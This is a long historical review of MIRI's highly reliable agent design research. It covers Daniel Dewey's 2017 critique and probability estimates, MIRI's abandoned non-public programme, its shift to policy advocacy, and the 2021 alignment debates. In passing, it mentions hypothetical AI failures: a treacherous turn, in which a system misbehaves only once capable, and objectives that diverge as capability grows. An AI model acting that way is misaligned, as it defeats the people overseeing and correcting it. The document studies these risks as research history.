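# Highly reliable agent design in retrospect: Dewey's 2017 critique, MIRI's change of course, and later verdicts

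## The 2017 dispute over highly reliable agent design

Highly reliable agent design (HRAD) is a line of artificial intelligence (AI) safety research that seeks a complete, principled description of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was among the first to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, pursued HRAD because it believed people could not safely build machines smarter than themselves without such a description. Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety funding at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017) that this research would probably not help much. MIRI's researchers disagreed. In 2020 MIRI reported that a separate, mostly unpublished research programme, begun in 2017, had largely failed. Meanwhile deep learning, the training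 of large neural networks on data, came to dominate AI.

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For some years its staff mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it adopted its present name and turned to technical research. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, grew out of a partnership with Good Ventures, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. In 2016 it recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, and promised to write more about them. Dewey, who had spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda for the grant decision, explained the reservations more fully in a 2017 post.

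### What HRAD tries to describe

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) named HRAD in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They wanted to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has. Their agenda had separate parts on how to choose good goals and how to make an agent tolerate its designers' errors, which Dewey's critique does not address.

Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, since no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. Claude Shannon resolved the puzzle in 1950 by describing ideal play as a search through the tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer who understands the idea can explain why a given shortcut ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for general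 intelligence. They accepted that practice often comes before theory, but argued that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people.

Dewey sorts the research into four topics: epistemology, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. The plainest example of a problem comes from decision theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When a computer program plays against an exact copy of itself, neither can physically affect the other, so standard causal reasoning treats the opponent's move as fixed and leads each program to defect. But the copy will always make the same move, so both would do better if they reasoned in a way that led them to cooperate. A better theory would take this logical link into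 account and define when it holds, including whether it holds if the opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language or makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

Epistemology here means a theory of learning. The standard ideal, Solomonoff induction, makes predictions using every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. It stands outside the world it observes, whereas a real AI system runs on hardware inside that world. HRAD researchers looked for a theory of induction that works for a reasoner inside the world and handles the possibility that other intelligent agents are simulating the reasoner.

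Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what a reasoner already knows but would take too long to work out. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball from one of two chutes. Probability theory assumes that anyone who knows which machine is in the box also knows where the ball will come out, but a real reasoner can know every part of the machine and still have to guess.

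Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is the problem of how an agent can trust a successor more capable than itself. The agent cannot check what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter. The agent also cannot assume that its own reasoning is sound and conclude that a successor that reasons the same way is sound too, because logicians showed in the 1930s that this sort of inference makes formal systems inconsistent.

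Ideally, solutions to all these problems would combine into one description of an agent, regardless of how much computation the agent would need. Dewey suggests that this description might look like a corrected version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent that learns about an arbitrary environment and acts to maximise a reward.

### The case for HRAD as Dewey understood it

Dewey had trouble getting a crisp argument for all this out of his conversations with MIRI. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed versions, found that these neither captured MIRI's views nor persuaded them, and fell back on a simple one. Its wording is his and that of Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director:

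1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact on the world, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design of an advanced system are likely to make it catastrophically misaligned, that is, to set it against what people want.

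If all three hold, designers without such a description will probably cause a catastrophe, and the way to avoid one is to start by understanding what they are doing. The argument rests on the general value of understanding as protection against dangers nobody has thought of, not on any particular failure or HRAD problem. Dewey compares HRAD to basic science in this respect and grants that basic science has an outstanding record, citing Maxwell, Einstein and Turing among others.

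Dewey accepted much of the argument. He agreed that AIXI, Solomonoff induction and causal decision theory are unsatisfying, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should worry about any advanced system if they have no description of it that gives them confidence. But he doubted that HRAD would provide such a description.

### Dewey's reservations

Dewey tentatively put the chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%. HRAD aims at what he calls complete axiomatic descriptions, which are sets of axioms that fully describe some aspect of reasoning and that researchers choose because the axioms, or their consequences, are desirable in themselves. He had found no case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. The closest precedents were AIXI and Solomonoff induction, and he could report only that two accomplished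 machine-learning researchers had found AIXI a useful source of inspiration. The descriptions might also need too much computation, and an approximation that needs less might lose their desirable properties. Or their concepts might not fit actual AI systems well enough to be useful. For example, one can perhaps describe a neural network that predicts its next input as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but that may not help anyone understand how the network could fail.

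Much of the 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look unlike the machine learning of 2017. If advanced AI came soon, it would be more likely to resemble existing methods, and HRAD would be less likely to apply. Open Philanthropy had reported a strong consensus among its technical advisers that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Dewey was not sure that MIRI disagreed with him about applicability. He thought the real difference might be in how each side rated the alternatives.

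Dewey lowered his estimate a little further because of how HRAD had been received. MIRI had submitted five papers and results for the 2016 grant, which were reviewed by four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision.

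This is fairly weak evidence, because few people were qualified to judge the work, and MIRI had predicted that reviewers with limited time would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. Dewey thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant step forward for philosophy, even though few philosophers had taken it up. He still counted the reception against HRAD, because the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and AI researchers had shown real interest in other problems that MIRI had raised, such as corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or shut it down). A commenter on the post objected that all four advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches that relied on it, so a shared blind spot might explain their verdict.

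Dewey gave about 75% probability to the claim that other research was more promising than highly reliable agent design, above all what he called learning to reason from humans. By this he meant training a system directly to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval, an idea he took largely from Christiano. If people would endorse every step of a system's reasoning, a very harmful decision could come only from a chain of endorsed steps. The system would not need to imitate people perfectly. Dewey quotes Christiano's argument that even the vaguest understanding of human beings is enough to know that the user does not want to die, and that a system which starts out roughly right will ask people what they want and avoid manipulating them. Designers could also train it to recognise unfamiliar situations and check with people before acting in them.

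Dewey expected these methods to apply to early advanced AI because they suited the AI research of the day and did not require researchers to find and solve every problem of reasoning beforehand. If a lack of theory did cause trouble, he thought some of it would probably show up in earlier systems, and researchers could develop the theory then. He made an exception for what Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, a failure that appears only when a system is already very capable. He went no higher than 75% because learned rules of reasoning might be much harder than formal ones to keep safe in systems far beyond human ability, parts of HRAD might turn out to be necessary, and very little work had been done on the question.

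One commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had looked for flaws in it. Christiano accepted the basic point but replied that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, since he was already writing pseudocode. He added that MIRI would face many of the same difficulties. For instance, Solomonoff induction has reliability problems similar to those of machine learning.

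### From 20% to 10%

Dewey combined these judgements into two estimates. For the first, he assumed that HRAD reached a high level of maturity while researchers did relatively little other work on alignment. He put the chance at about 20% that HRAD would then significantly help AI researchers build aligned systems around the time it first became possible to build any advanced AI. He lowered the estimate to about 10% if researchers also did a reasonable amount of other alignment work, because HRAD would have less to add. He thought the lower figure should guide decisions.

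The 10% is therefore Dewey's credence that HRAD would be useful if the research succeeded. It does not include MIRI's chance of completing the theory, and it is not a forecast of whether AI will go well. Dewey gave no formula for it. Multiplying 20% by the 25% chance that the alternatives are not the better bet would give 5%, so he seems to have allowed some chance that HRAD would help even where other methods do well. His respect for MIRI's researchers, who were optimistic about HRAD, also raised the lowest credence he was willing to give. He thought it would be wrong to put the chance that they were closer to the truth than he was as low as 1%. He also thought it very likely that parts of his write-up were mistaken or miscalibrated, though he did not know which.

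Dewey supported funding some HRAD work but was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to do more of it. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants in this area to come from increasing the number of people who knew both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI, and he thought HRAD was poor at attracting them. But other funders were likely to neglect HRAD, so money for it could make a difference that money elsewhere would not, and MIRI could use new funds quickly. Dewey wanted enough research to continue for evidence about its usefulness to build up and for other AI researchers to come across it, and he thought MIRI's existing size was about right for that. A commenter doubted that this followed, arguing that if a topic had a 10% chance of being instrumental in averting disaster, as many people as were available should work on it.

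### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, answered in the comments. He called the three-premise argument a decent summary and reworded the last premise to say that designers can make many mistakes early on that look small but leave the resulting system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to the choice in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a null character instead of storing the text's length at the start. A program that misses the marker can access memory it should not, and the choice is still a major source of security holes decades later.

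The rewording makes the argument much more moderate. Soares did not think that the code of an advanced AI had to be free of bugs or come with a proof of safety. He thought a serious design flaw would most likely keep the system from working, though it might instead make the system misaligned in ways its developers could easily see. He worried that a careful team could tell its system was misaligned but be unable to work out a fix in a reasonable time, because a method for directing a system's reasoning at the right problem is hard to improvise late in development.

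He also gave less weight than Dewey had to dangers nobody has thought of. MIRI had specific failures in mind, such as an objective that matches the intended one while a system is weak but diverges from it as the system grows more capable. But it did not expect the solution to each HRAD problem to prevent one particular failure. Its researchers studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world has to deal with it, and because designers who broadly understand how a system reasons can guard against many failures at once. Dewey found this confusing because Soares had said that MIRI often focused on foreseeable failures, and then gave an example in which no concrete failure guided the choice of problem. In a further reply, MIRI's side explained that the known failures shaped the research as a whole, and that HRAD should help with them "in a gestalt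 way".

On the lack of precedents, Soares largely granted Dewey's point about complete axiomatic descriptions. He thought AIXI had had little influence, partly because it combined ideas the field was already using. He preferred to cite Shannon, Turing and Bayes, and how Bayesian arguments help machine-learning researchers justify their methods. This is an easier test for a theory to pass than Dewey's. Probability theory is useful in machine learning although nobody derives a whole AI system from it, and HRAD might be useful in the same way. How much this answers Dewey depends on what HRAD was supposed to deliver, which MIRI's supporters had described in more than one way.

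### What HRAD was supposed to deliver

*Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (Rice, 2020) reviewed the public arguments and concluded that it was not even clear what the disagreement was about. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) developed that review into four cases for the research.

The most modest claim, incidental utility, is that HRAD produces something of value for AI safety, whether or not other research would produce more. This is easy to defend, and for that reason does little to help a funder choose between HRAD and other work. The researcher Wei Dai has defended decision theory on such grounds, though he has also said that the danger of speeding up AI capabilities is a reason to leave the subject.

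Deconfusion is MIRI's word for making a muddled subject clear enough to think about without contradictions. The argument for HRAD as deconfusion is that designers who are less confused about agency and reasoning will be better at foreseeing and fixing problems, even if no exact theory ever emerges. MIRI's staff compared building advanced AI without this understanding to planning a Moon rocket without calculus. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that an imprecise theory can help so indirectly. HRAD would have to improve people's understanding of machine learning, which would in turn have to make advanced AI safer.

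Precise specification requires a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up. Abram Demski of MIRI expected this to become possible eventually. Critics reply either that good reasoning is too messy for any such theory, or that the theory could exist and still not help. Rice and Manheim read Dewey as mainly making the second objection, because in his remarks about AIXI and computing requirements he accepts that the theory could exist but questions its usefulness.

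Prediction is the most ambitious case. It requires a theory that would let people work out roughly what any agent will do, including an opaque neural network. Rice and Manheim express the difference in logical notation, where P(x) means that people can understand and predict AI system x in a satisfying way. Precise specification requires only that this be true of at least one advanced system (∃x P(x)), while prediction requires that it be true of all of them (∀x P(x)). They found no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction case, although AI safety researcher John Wentworth has said that he is pursuing it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI told Rice that deconfusion and precise specification sounded approximately right to him, and that he did not expect a theory of arbitrary agents to be attainable in the critical period when advanced AI is new.

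Rice also wrote out the strong position, that HRAD is the most important technical research in alignment, as a single formula:

M ∧ (I ∨ (T ∧ U) ∨ R)

Here M means that safety research on machine learning is not promising, I means that even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align AI, T means that a precise theory can be found, U means that such a theory would help, and R means that a theory for predicting arbitrary agents can be found. Dewey's 75% counts against M, and his 25% counts mostly against U. If M is false, HRAD should not take priority, whatever else is true, though it may still deserve some funding. If only U is false, a defender can still argue from I, which is close to Soares's position in 2017.

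The success of deep learning weakens U most, because developers who train networks are not building agents from a theory of rationality. It weakens I less, because clearer concepts could still help people think about trained systems, though that claim is so loose that it is hard to test. R would become more valuable if advanced AI consisted of networks that nobody understands, since a theory of arbitrary agents would cover those networks too.

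## What MIRI reported about its research and strategy

By the end of 2020 MIRI's leaders had lost hope in the research programme they had begun in 2017. By 2024 they had also lost hope in agent foundations, the wider theoretical study of agency and reasoning that includes HRAD. Readers often confuse these two decisions and take the first as an admission that HRAD had failed. Nearly all the evidence about either decision comes from MIRI itself.

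### The research directions begun in 2017

Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, wrote that the ideas behind the new programme came from himself, Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. The programme's most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains a neural network by making many small changes to its internal numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted a method that would apply as widely, even if it was slower or harder to use, and would produce systems whose workings people could understand and direct. The researchers also hoped to make parts of cognition transparent without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI, and they planned experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software.

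Much of the work was programming, often in Haskell. MIRI's researchers built software to test their intuitions, and Soares thought that good engineers from many backgrounds could speed this up, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI also continued its older agent foundations work, which Soares called a major focus and described as the study of embedded agency, meaning agents that are smaller than the world they inhabit and have to reason about themselves.

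Both programmes aimed at deconfusion. Soares's example was logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. MIRI could now write down a theory that did this sensibly, which no one there could do a few years earlier. Soares agreed that machine-learning researchers did not use logical induction or MIRI's decision theory, and said they were not supposed to. Dewey had counted the lack of practical use against HRAD, so he and Soares disagreed about what would count as evidence. But Soares's standard made progress hard for anyone else to check. He acknowledged that the case that MIRI was becoming less confused rested, for the moment, mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

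MIRI's research became even harder to check when it stopped publishing most of its results. Under the new policy, research stayed internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release it. One reason was that a better theory of optimisation might help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. Soares thought it very difficult to tell in advance whether a new insight would resemble interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, which makes the result more trustworthy but doesn't speed up the computer. Probability theory was central to the invention of machine learning. He also reported that researchers who worried about contributing to more powerful AI avoided whole areas of thought, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats. MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, raise money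 and get useful criticism, but judged that the research would still go faster overall.

Soares added that the danger of helping others build more powerful AI would matter less if deep learning was already close to producing advanced AI. In that case, he wrote, most of the value of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. Dewey's doubts about HRAD had depended on much the same condition.

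A year later MIRI was still hopeful. It had hired eight researchers in two years, and a ninth was about to join, bringing the team to 20. In MIRI's fundraising post of December 2019, Soares said that progress had been slower than he expected but steady, and that he felt less confused each week. He gave the example of noticing that one branch of mathematics was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results, but expected some reasonably soon. Within another year he had given up on the programme as his main focus. At least in this case, his sense of growing clarity was a poor guide to whether the work would succeed.

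### The project that "largely failed"

Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, announced the change of course in MIRI's December 2020 update and quoted Soares on the reasons. The non-public research that had most excited Soares was an attempt to find practical foundations for alignable AI that did not rely on gradient descent. Soares said it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was flawed.

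Slow progress was part of the problem. Soares thought that alignment researchers were working to a deadline, and that it was better to drop a project that moved too slowly for one with a real chance of shaping the first advanced systems. He and many colleagues still had some hope for the theory. Some staff kept trying to rescue the project, while others turned to different experiments or left MIRI.

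After the failure, MIRI's research leaders remained quite pessimistic about most of the alternative proposals they had seen, and they expected their next work to differ from what was popular elsewhere. MIRI therefore conceded nothing on Dewey's main comparison, which was between HRAD and learning to reason from humans. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $4.38 million that year, despite the reservations it had published in 2016 and 2017.

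MIRI did not declare HRAD a failure in this update. In a shorter notice, it specified that it was scaling back the research it had described in 2018, and Bourgon went on to praise two pieces of public work in agent foundations. One was Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames. The usual model of an agent assumes a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment, with set channels for observation and action. Garrabrant instead derives the boundary from how one chooses to divide up a situation. The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which models how an agent can reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses it can consider, as will often happen to an agent smaller than its world. Both theories continue HRAD's effort to describe a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about.

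A forum user took the update to mean that MIRI was giving up on its approach to agent foundations. A MIRI employee replied that this work was continuing and that MIRI was scaling back only the directions begun in 2017. The employee explicitly counted HRAD as part of agent foundations.

MIRI's later accounts don't clearly separate the two programmes. MIRI now says on its history page that in 2020 its leaders became pessimistic that its "existing research directions" would produce results in time. At the end of 2024, it wrote that it had begun to scale back its alignment research as a whole in late 2020 and 2021. Bourgon has also described MIRI's support for both programmes in 2021 and 2022 as smaller in scale. So agent foundations probably lost support soon after the 2020 update, even though the update was about the other programme.

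### What the failure implies for HRAD

The failed project is relevant to HRAD because the two shared premises. In 2018 Soares called the new work "quite contiguous" with agent foundations and warned that anyone who was not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by it either. Both programmes assumed that AI built on the principles of the day would be too opaque to align, and that a small group could find better concepts before anyone built advanced AI. The failure is most clearly evidence against the second assumption and is little evidence about the first, which MIRI's leaders still held.

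HRAD could be worthwhile even if it only helped people think more clearly. The new programme also sought a widely usable alternative to gradient descent, a much more demanding goal and closer to what Rice and Manheim call precise specification. If the new programme failed because nobody could find a method that was both general and transparent, HRAD might still be justified as deconfusion. But if the theory itself was flawed, HRAD might share the problem, since many of the same people had developed both from similar ideas.

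Soares could not choose between these explanations, and MIRI published too little for outsiders to decide. His testimony is good evidence that he lost hope and stopped for the reasons he gave, but it cannot establish whether the theory was wrong or just too slow to develop.

Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, gave some testimony that MIRI's way of working was at fault. He had the impression that secrecy slowed research significantly by cutting it off from outside feedback, although some colleagues disagreed. He also recalled an assumption at MIRI that something would happen if its researchers came up with something good enough, but it was never clear to him what. Demski belonged to the agent foundations team but was writing about secret research in general, so his account is only indirect evidence about the 2017 programme.

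During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a commenter asked which of its past projects had been successes and which had been justifiable failures. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because it had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. The employee considered a later research push, a large project built around a speculative idea, to have been the right bet but said it had yielded essentially nothing.

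The employee dated this push to 2020 and 2021, but MIRI began its programme in 2017 and was already winding it down by December 2020. The comment may refer loosely to that programme or to something that followed it. The praise for agent foundations is for its influence on how researchers think about agency. That influence does not show that the work would help anyone build an aligned system, which was Dewey's question.

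### The turn to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a more promising plan and debating with other alignment researchers. Its annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out through hard work alone. On 1 April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", as Kraus recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025).

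In 2023 MIRI's leaders became slightly more hopeful because the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. But OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also more impressive than some of the leaders had expected, which made it more plausible that people could build dangerous AI with few or no new algorithms. In MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Bourgon, who had become chief executive, wrote that MIRI would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans and would explain the danger to a wide audience, while continuing some research. In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, staff described public communication and policy change as the organisation's new top priority.

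This reversed MIRI's position in 2018, when Soares insisted that its purpose was research and that its time was better spent on research than on outreach. Bourgon said that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. Time was again central to the argument, and when MIRI polled its researchers in autumn 2023, they gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence.

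One person disagreed in a note to the update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater advantage beyond the short term. In this person's view, MIRI could use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that would support regulation, and could try to persuade government scientists and AI companies with technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments. The dissenter expected more from this than from seeking major new laws within three years.

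### The end of the agent foundations team

The agent foundations team, which Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored, remained at MIRI after the strategy update. But according to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, the team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of that month, and its members would continue as independent researchers. As AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly doubtful that this type of work would yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or keeping it as a separate group with its own funding. They praised its work but decided that parting ways made the most sense. Demski wrote more bluntly that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its change of strategy.

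This is the closest MIRI has come to a verdict on HRAD. Dewey doubted that even a mature theory would help, whereas MIRI's leaders doubted that the research would produce significant results soon enough. Either doubt could be right without the other, but if both are, the case for funding HRAD in 2017 was weaker than Dewey's figure suggests.

A reader of the newsletter found the decision puzzling and asked why MIRI would not support research that needed more time if it wanted a pause in AI development to provide that time. A commenter speaking for MIRI (2024) replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it themselves. The commenter nevertheless thought it was good that the research existed. This suggests that lack of time was not the only consideration, because a long enough pause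 would solve that problem. But the commenter gave no technical reason for preferring other research.

Demski continued what he calls the tiling agents programme, which builds on HRAD's work on Vingean reflection. Its aim is to determine when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties such as safety. Supporters of the former team set up a network called AFFINE and applied for funding on behalf of several of its members, but received relatively little.

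### Campaigning for a halt

MIRI's best-known work since then is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) reported that members of the US Congress had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, but MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence.

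A second group at MIRI, the Technical Governance Team, studies how governments could bring about and enforce a halt. It has looked at whether governments could monitor the computing power used for frontier AI, and it contributed to the working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, where Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose to stop dangerous advances in AI capabilities while preserving access to current, safe applications.

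MIRI did not know whether the donors who had paid for its alignment research would also pay for this. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years and raised $3.4 million towards a target of $6 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant. More than half of the roughly 350 donors were new. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported two further gifts, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures. Together with the fundraiser, these roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

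Little of MIRI's 2026 budget was for the kind of research Dewey was asked to judge. Its central estimate was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, a category that includes most of its governance work. MIRI said it still supported a small amount of technical alignment research in-house.

By mid-2026 MIRI was also running a daily news service about AI, which it introduced in *Announcing* (2026). Its governance researchers had also written six papers for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Later that year, MIRI published a policy statement by Aaron Scher of the governance team. Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed the statement on MIRI's behalf.

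MIRI now says its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that anyone alive should try to solve it. According to the 2024 strategy update, both think humanity should first find ways to make people more intelligent, for example by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to those people.

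## The late 2021 conversations and the record of deep learning

In the autumn of 2021, less than a year after MIRI reported that its main research push had largely failed, its leaders tried to find out why other alignment researchers disagreed with them. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* collects logs of the resulting online discussions, which MIRI published almost unedited. Yudkowsky's opponents included Richard Ngo, who had moved to OpenAI by the time the logs appeared, and Paul Christiano, whose ideas Dewey had preferred to HRAD. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute and Rohin Shah of DeepMind also took part. They argued about how hard alignment is, how sudden the arrival of powerful AI will be and how governments will respond to it.

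Two of these debates are relevant to HRAD. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether capable reasoning has a common structure that a theory could describe. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how gradually AI would improve, which affects how much practice people will get before it becomes dangerous.

### Whether powerful reasoning has a common structure

Ngo and Yudkowsky began their discussion on 5 September 2021, with Soares as moderator. Ngo agreed that people would struggle to align arbitrarily capable systems, but he thought AI might be doing most of the alignment work by the time such systems existed. He argued that a system that learns mainly by predicting things or answering questions might understand the world better than people do and still lack the machinery that makes people pursue goals. Humans evolved under constant pressure to survive and compete, he reasoned, but developers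 wouldn't need to train an AI scientist that way.

Yudkowsky replied that these abilities are hard to separate. He compared the problem to building a system that drives red cars. A designer could try to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but could not make it excellent at driving red cars and unable to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. He thought that proving theorems, doing science and taking over the world all involve searching for actions that lead to a desired result. He said that people who don't know what the tasks share will overestimate how far they can develop one ability without getting the others. Ngo pointed out an opposite bias, that people who don't know how different abilities work will tend to lump them together, and Yudkowsky accepted this.

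Yudkowsky and Ngo came closest to agreeing about mathematics. Yudkowsky thought a system might prove theorems somewhat beyond human reach by memorising many shallow patterns and searching widely, without acquiring goals in the wider world. Science worried him more, because a scientific system has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments, and people have to be able to judge its results. Ngo saw these as matters of degree. A system that analyses data from a particle collider, for example, needs to know much less about its own effects on the world than one that runs a company. Since both men thought a superhuman theorem prover could be fairly harmless, AI's later success in mathematics is little evidence for one view over the other.

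They also disagreed about GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Ngo took it as some evidence that a system can reason without pursuing goals, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without acting much like an agent. Yudkowsky thought it relied on a vast number of memorised shallow patterns, and suspected that making such networks larger would not be enough to produce artificial general intelligence. He expected the first dangerous system to have a setting that could be turned up to make it more capable, such as the depth of a search, and GPT-3 had no such setting.

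In their second conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how much to trust an abstract theory of intelligence. Ngo brought up Yudkowsky's older arguments with the economist Robin Hanson about how fast AI would advance. Yudkowsky had focused on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves its own design. Deep learning then produced capable systems without it, largely through more computing power. Yudkowsky said he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. He still believed that a sufficiently capable system would improve itself very fast, but something else had happened first. Ngo replied that the argument had assumed, without stating it, that nothing else would make self-improvement much less relevant, and that this assumption had turned out to be false.

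HRAD is open to the same objection. A theory of ideal reasoning can be correct but still of little use for the systems people build first, which is how Rice and Manheim understood Dewey's main doubt.

Ngo and Yudkowsky then argued about expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice and one of the starting points for HRAD. An ideal agent in this theory considers the possible outcomes *o* of each action *a* and chooses the action with the highest value of

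Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where P is the probability of the outcome and U is how much the agent wants it. Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky answered that it predicts, for instance, that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making it. He thought such predictions counted even though common sense had made them earlier. He compared them to the prediction of evolutionary psychology that people enjoy sex, which impresses nobody because everyone knows it already.

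This did not satisfy Ngo. He argued that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they have already seen, and that scientists guard against this by making predictions that could turn out false. He also expected a deep theory to be useful in unexpected places, as probability theory was when it led to the central limit theorem. Yudkowsky replied that by this standard he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, which seemed too easy to him. He added that there are only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and that people who refuse to draw conclusions from them will just rely on theories they haven't stated.

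Yudkowsky's one prediction about machines was that a large network trained until it can solve many new problems will by default weigh outcomes roughly by their value and likelihood. This prediction is too vague to test easily. Ngo had the stronger argument in this exchange, because almost any account of purposeful behaviour would fit Yudkowsky's examples. Those examples support expected utility as a rough description of people, but they give little reason to be confident about what a trained network will do in circumstances nobody has observed.

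### Gradual progress and the Olympiad wager

Soares suggested that much of the disagreement was about timing. Ngo hoped for a long period in which AI was capable enough to be useful and to teach people practical alignment, but not yet capable of ending the world. Yudkowsky did not rule this out, but said he would be very pleasantly surprised if people spent five years using systems that could dramatically increase the world's output.

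Christiano expected more gradual progress, with AI greatly speeding up economic growth before the most dangerous systems arrived. Yudkowsky expected a sudden change. He thought AI would have little economic effect beforehand, partly because regulation would keep people from using early systems. According to MIRI's index of the conversations, they also discussed why anyone should expect early prototypes to have little impact.

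Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet that would be settled while they were both alive. Yudkowsky named events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he did not expect a model that expensive until after people had faced the main risk from AI. They did find a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students try to solve six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. About 8% of contestants win gold.

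Christiano (2022) set out the terms of the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI system built before the IMO would win gold under the usual time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Neither thought it likely. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

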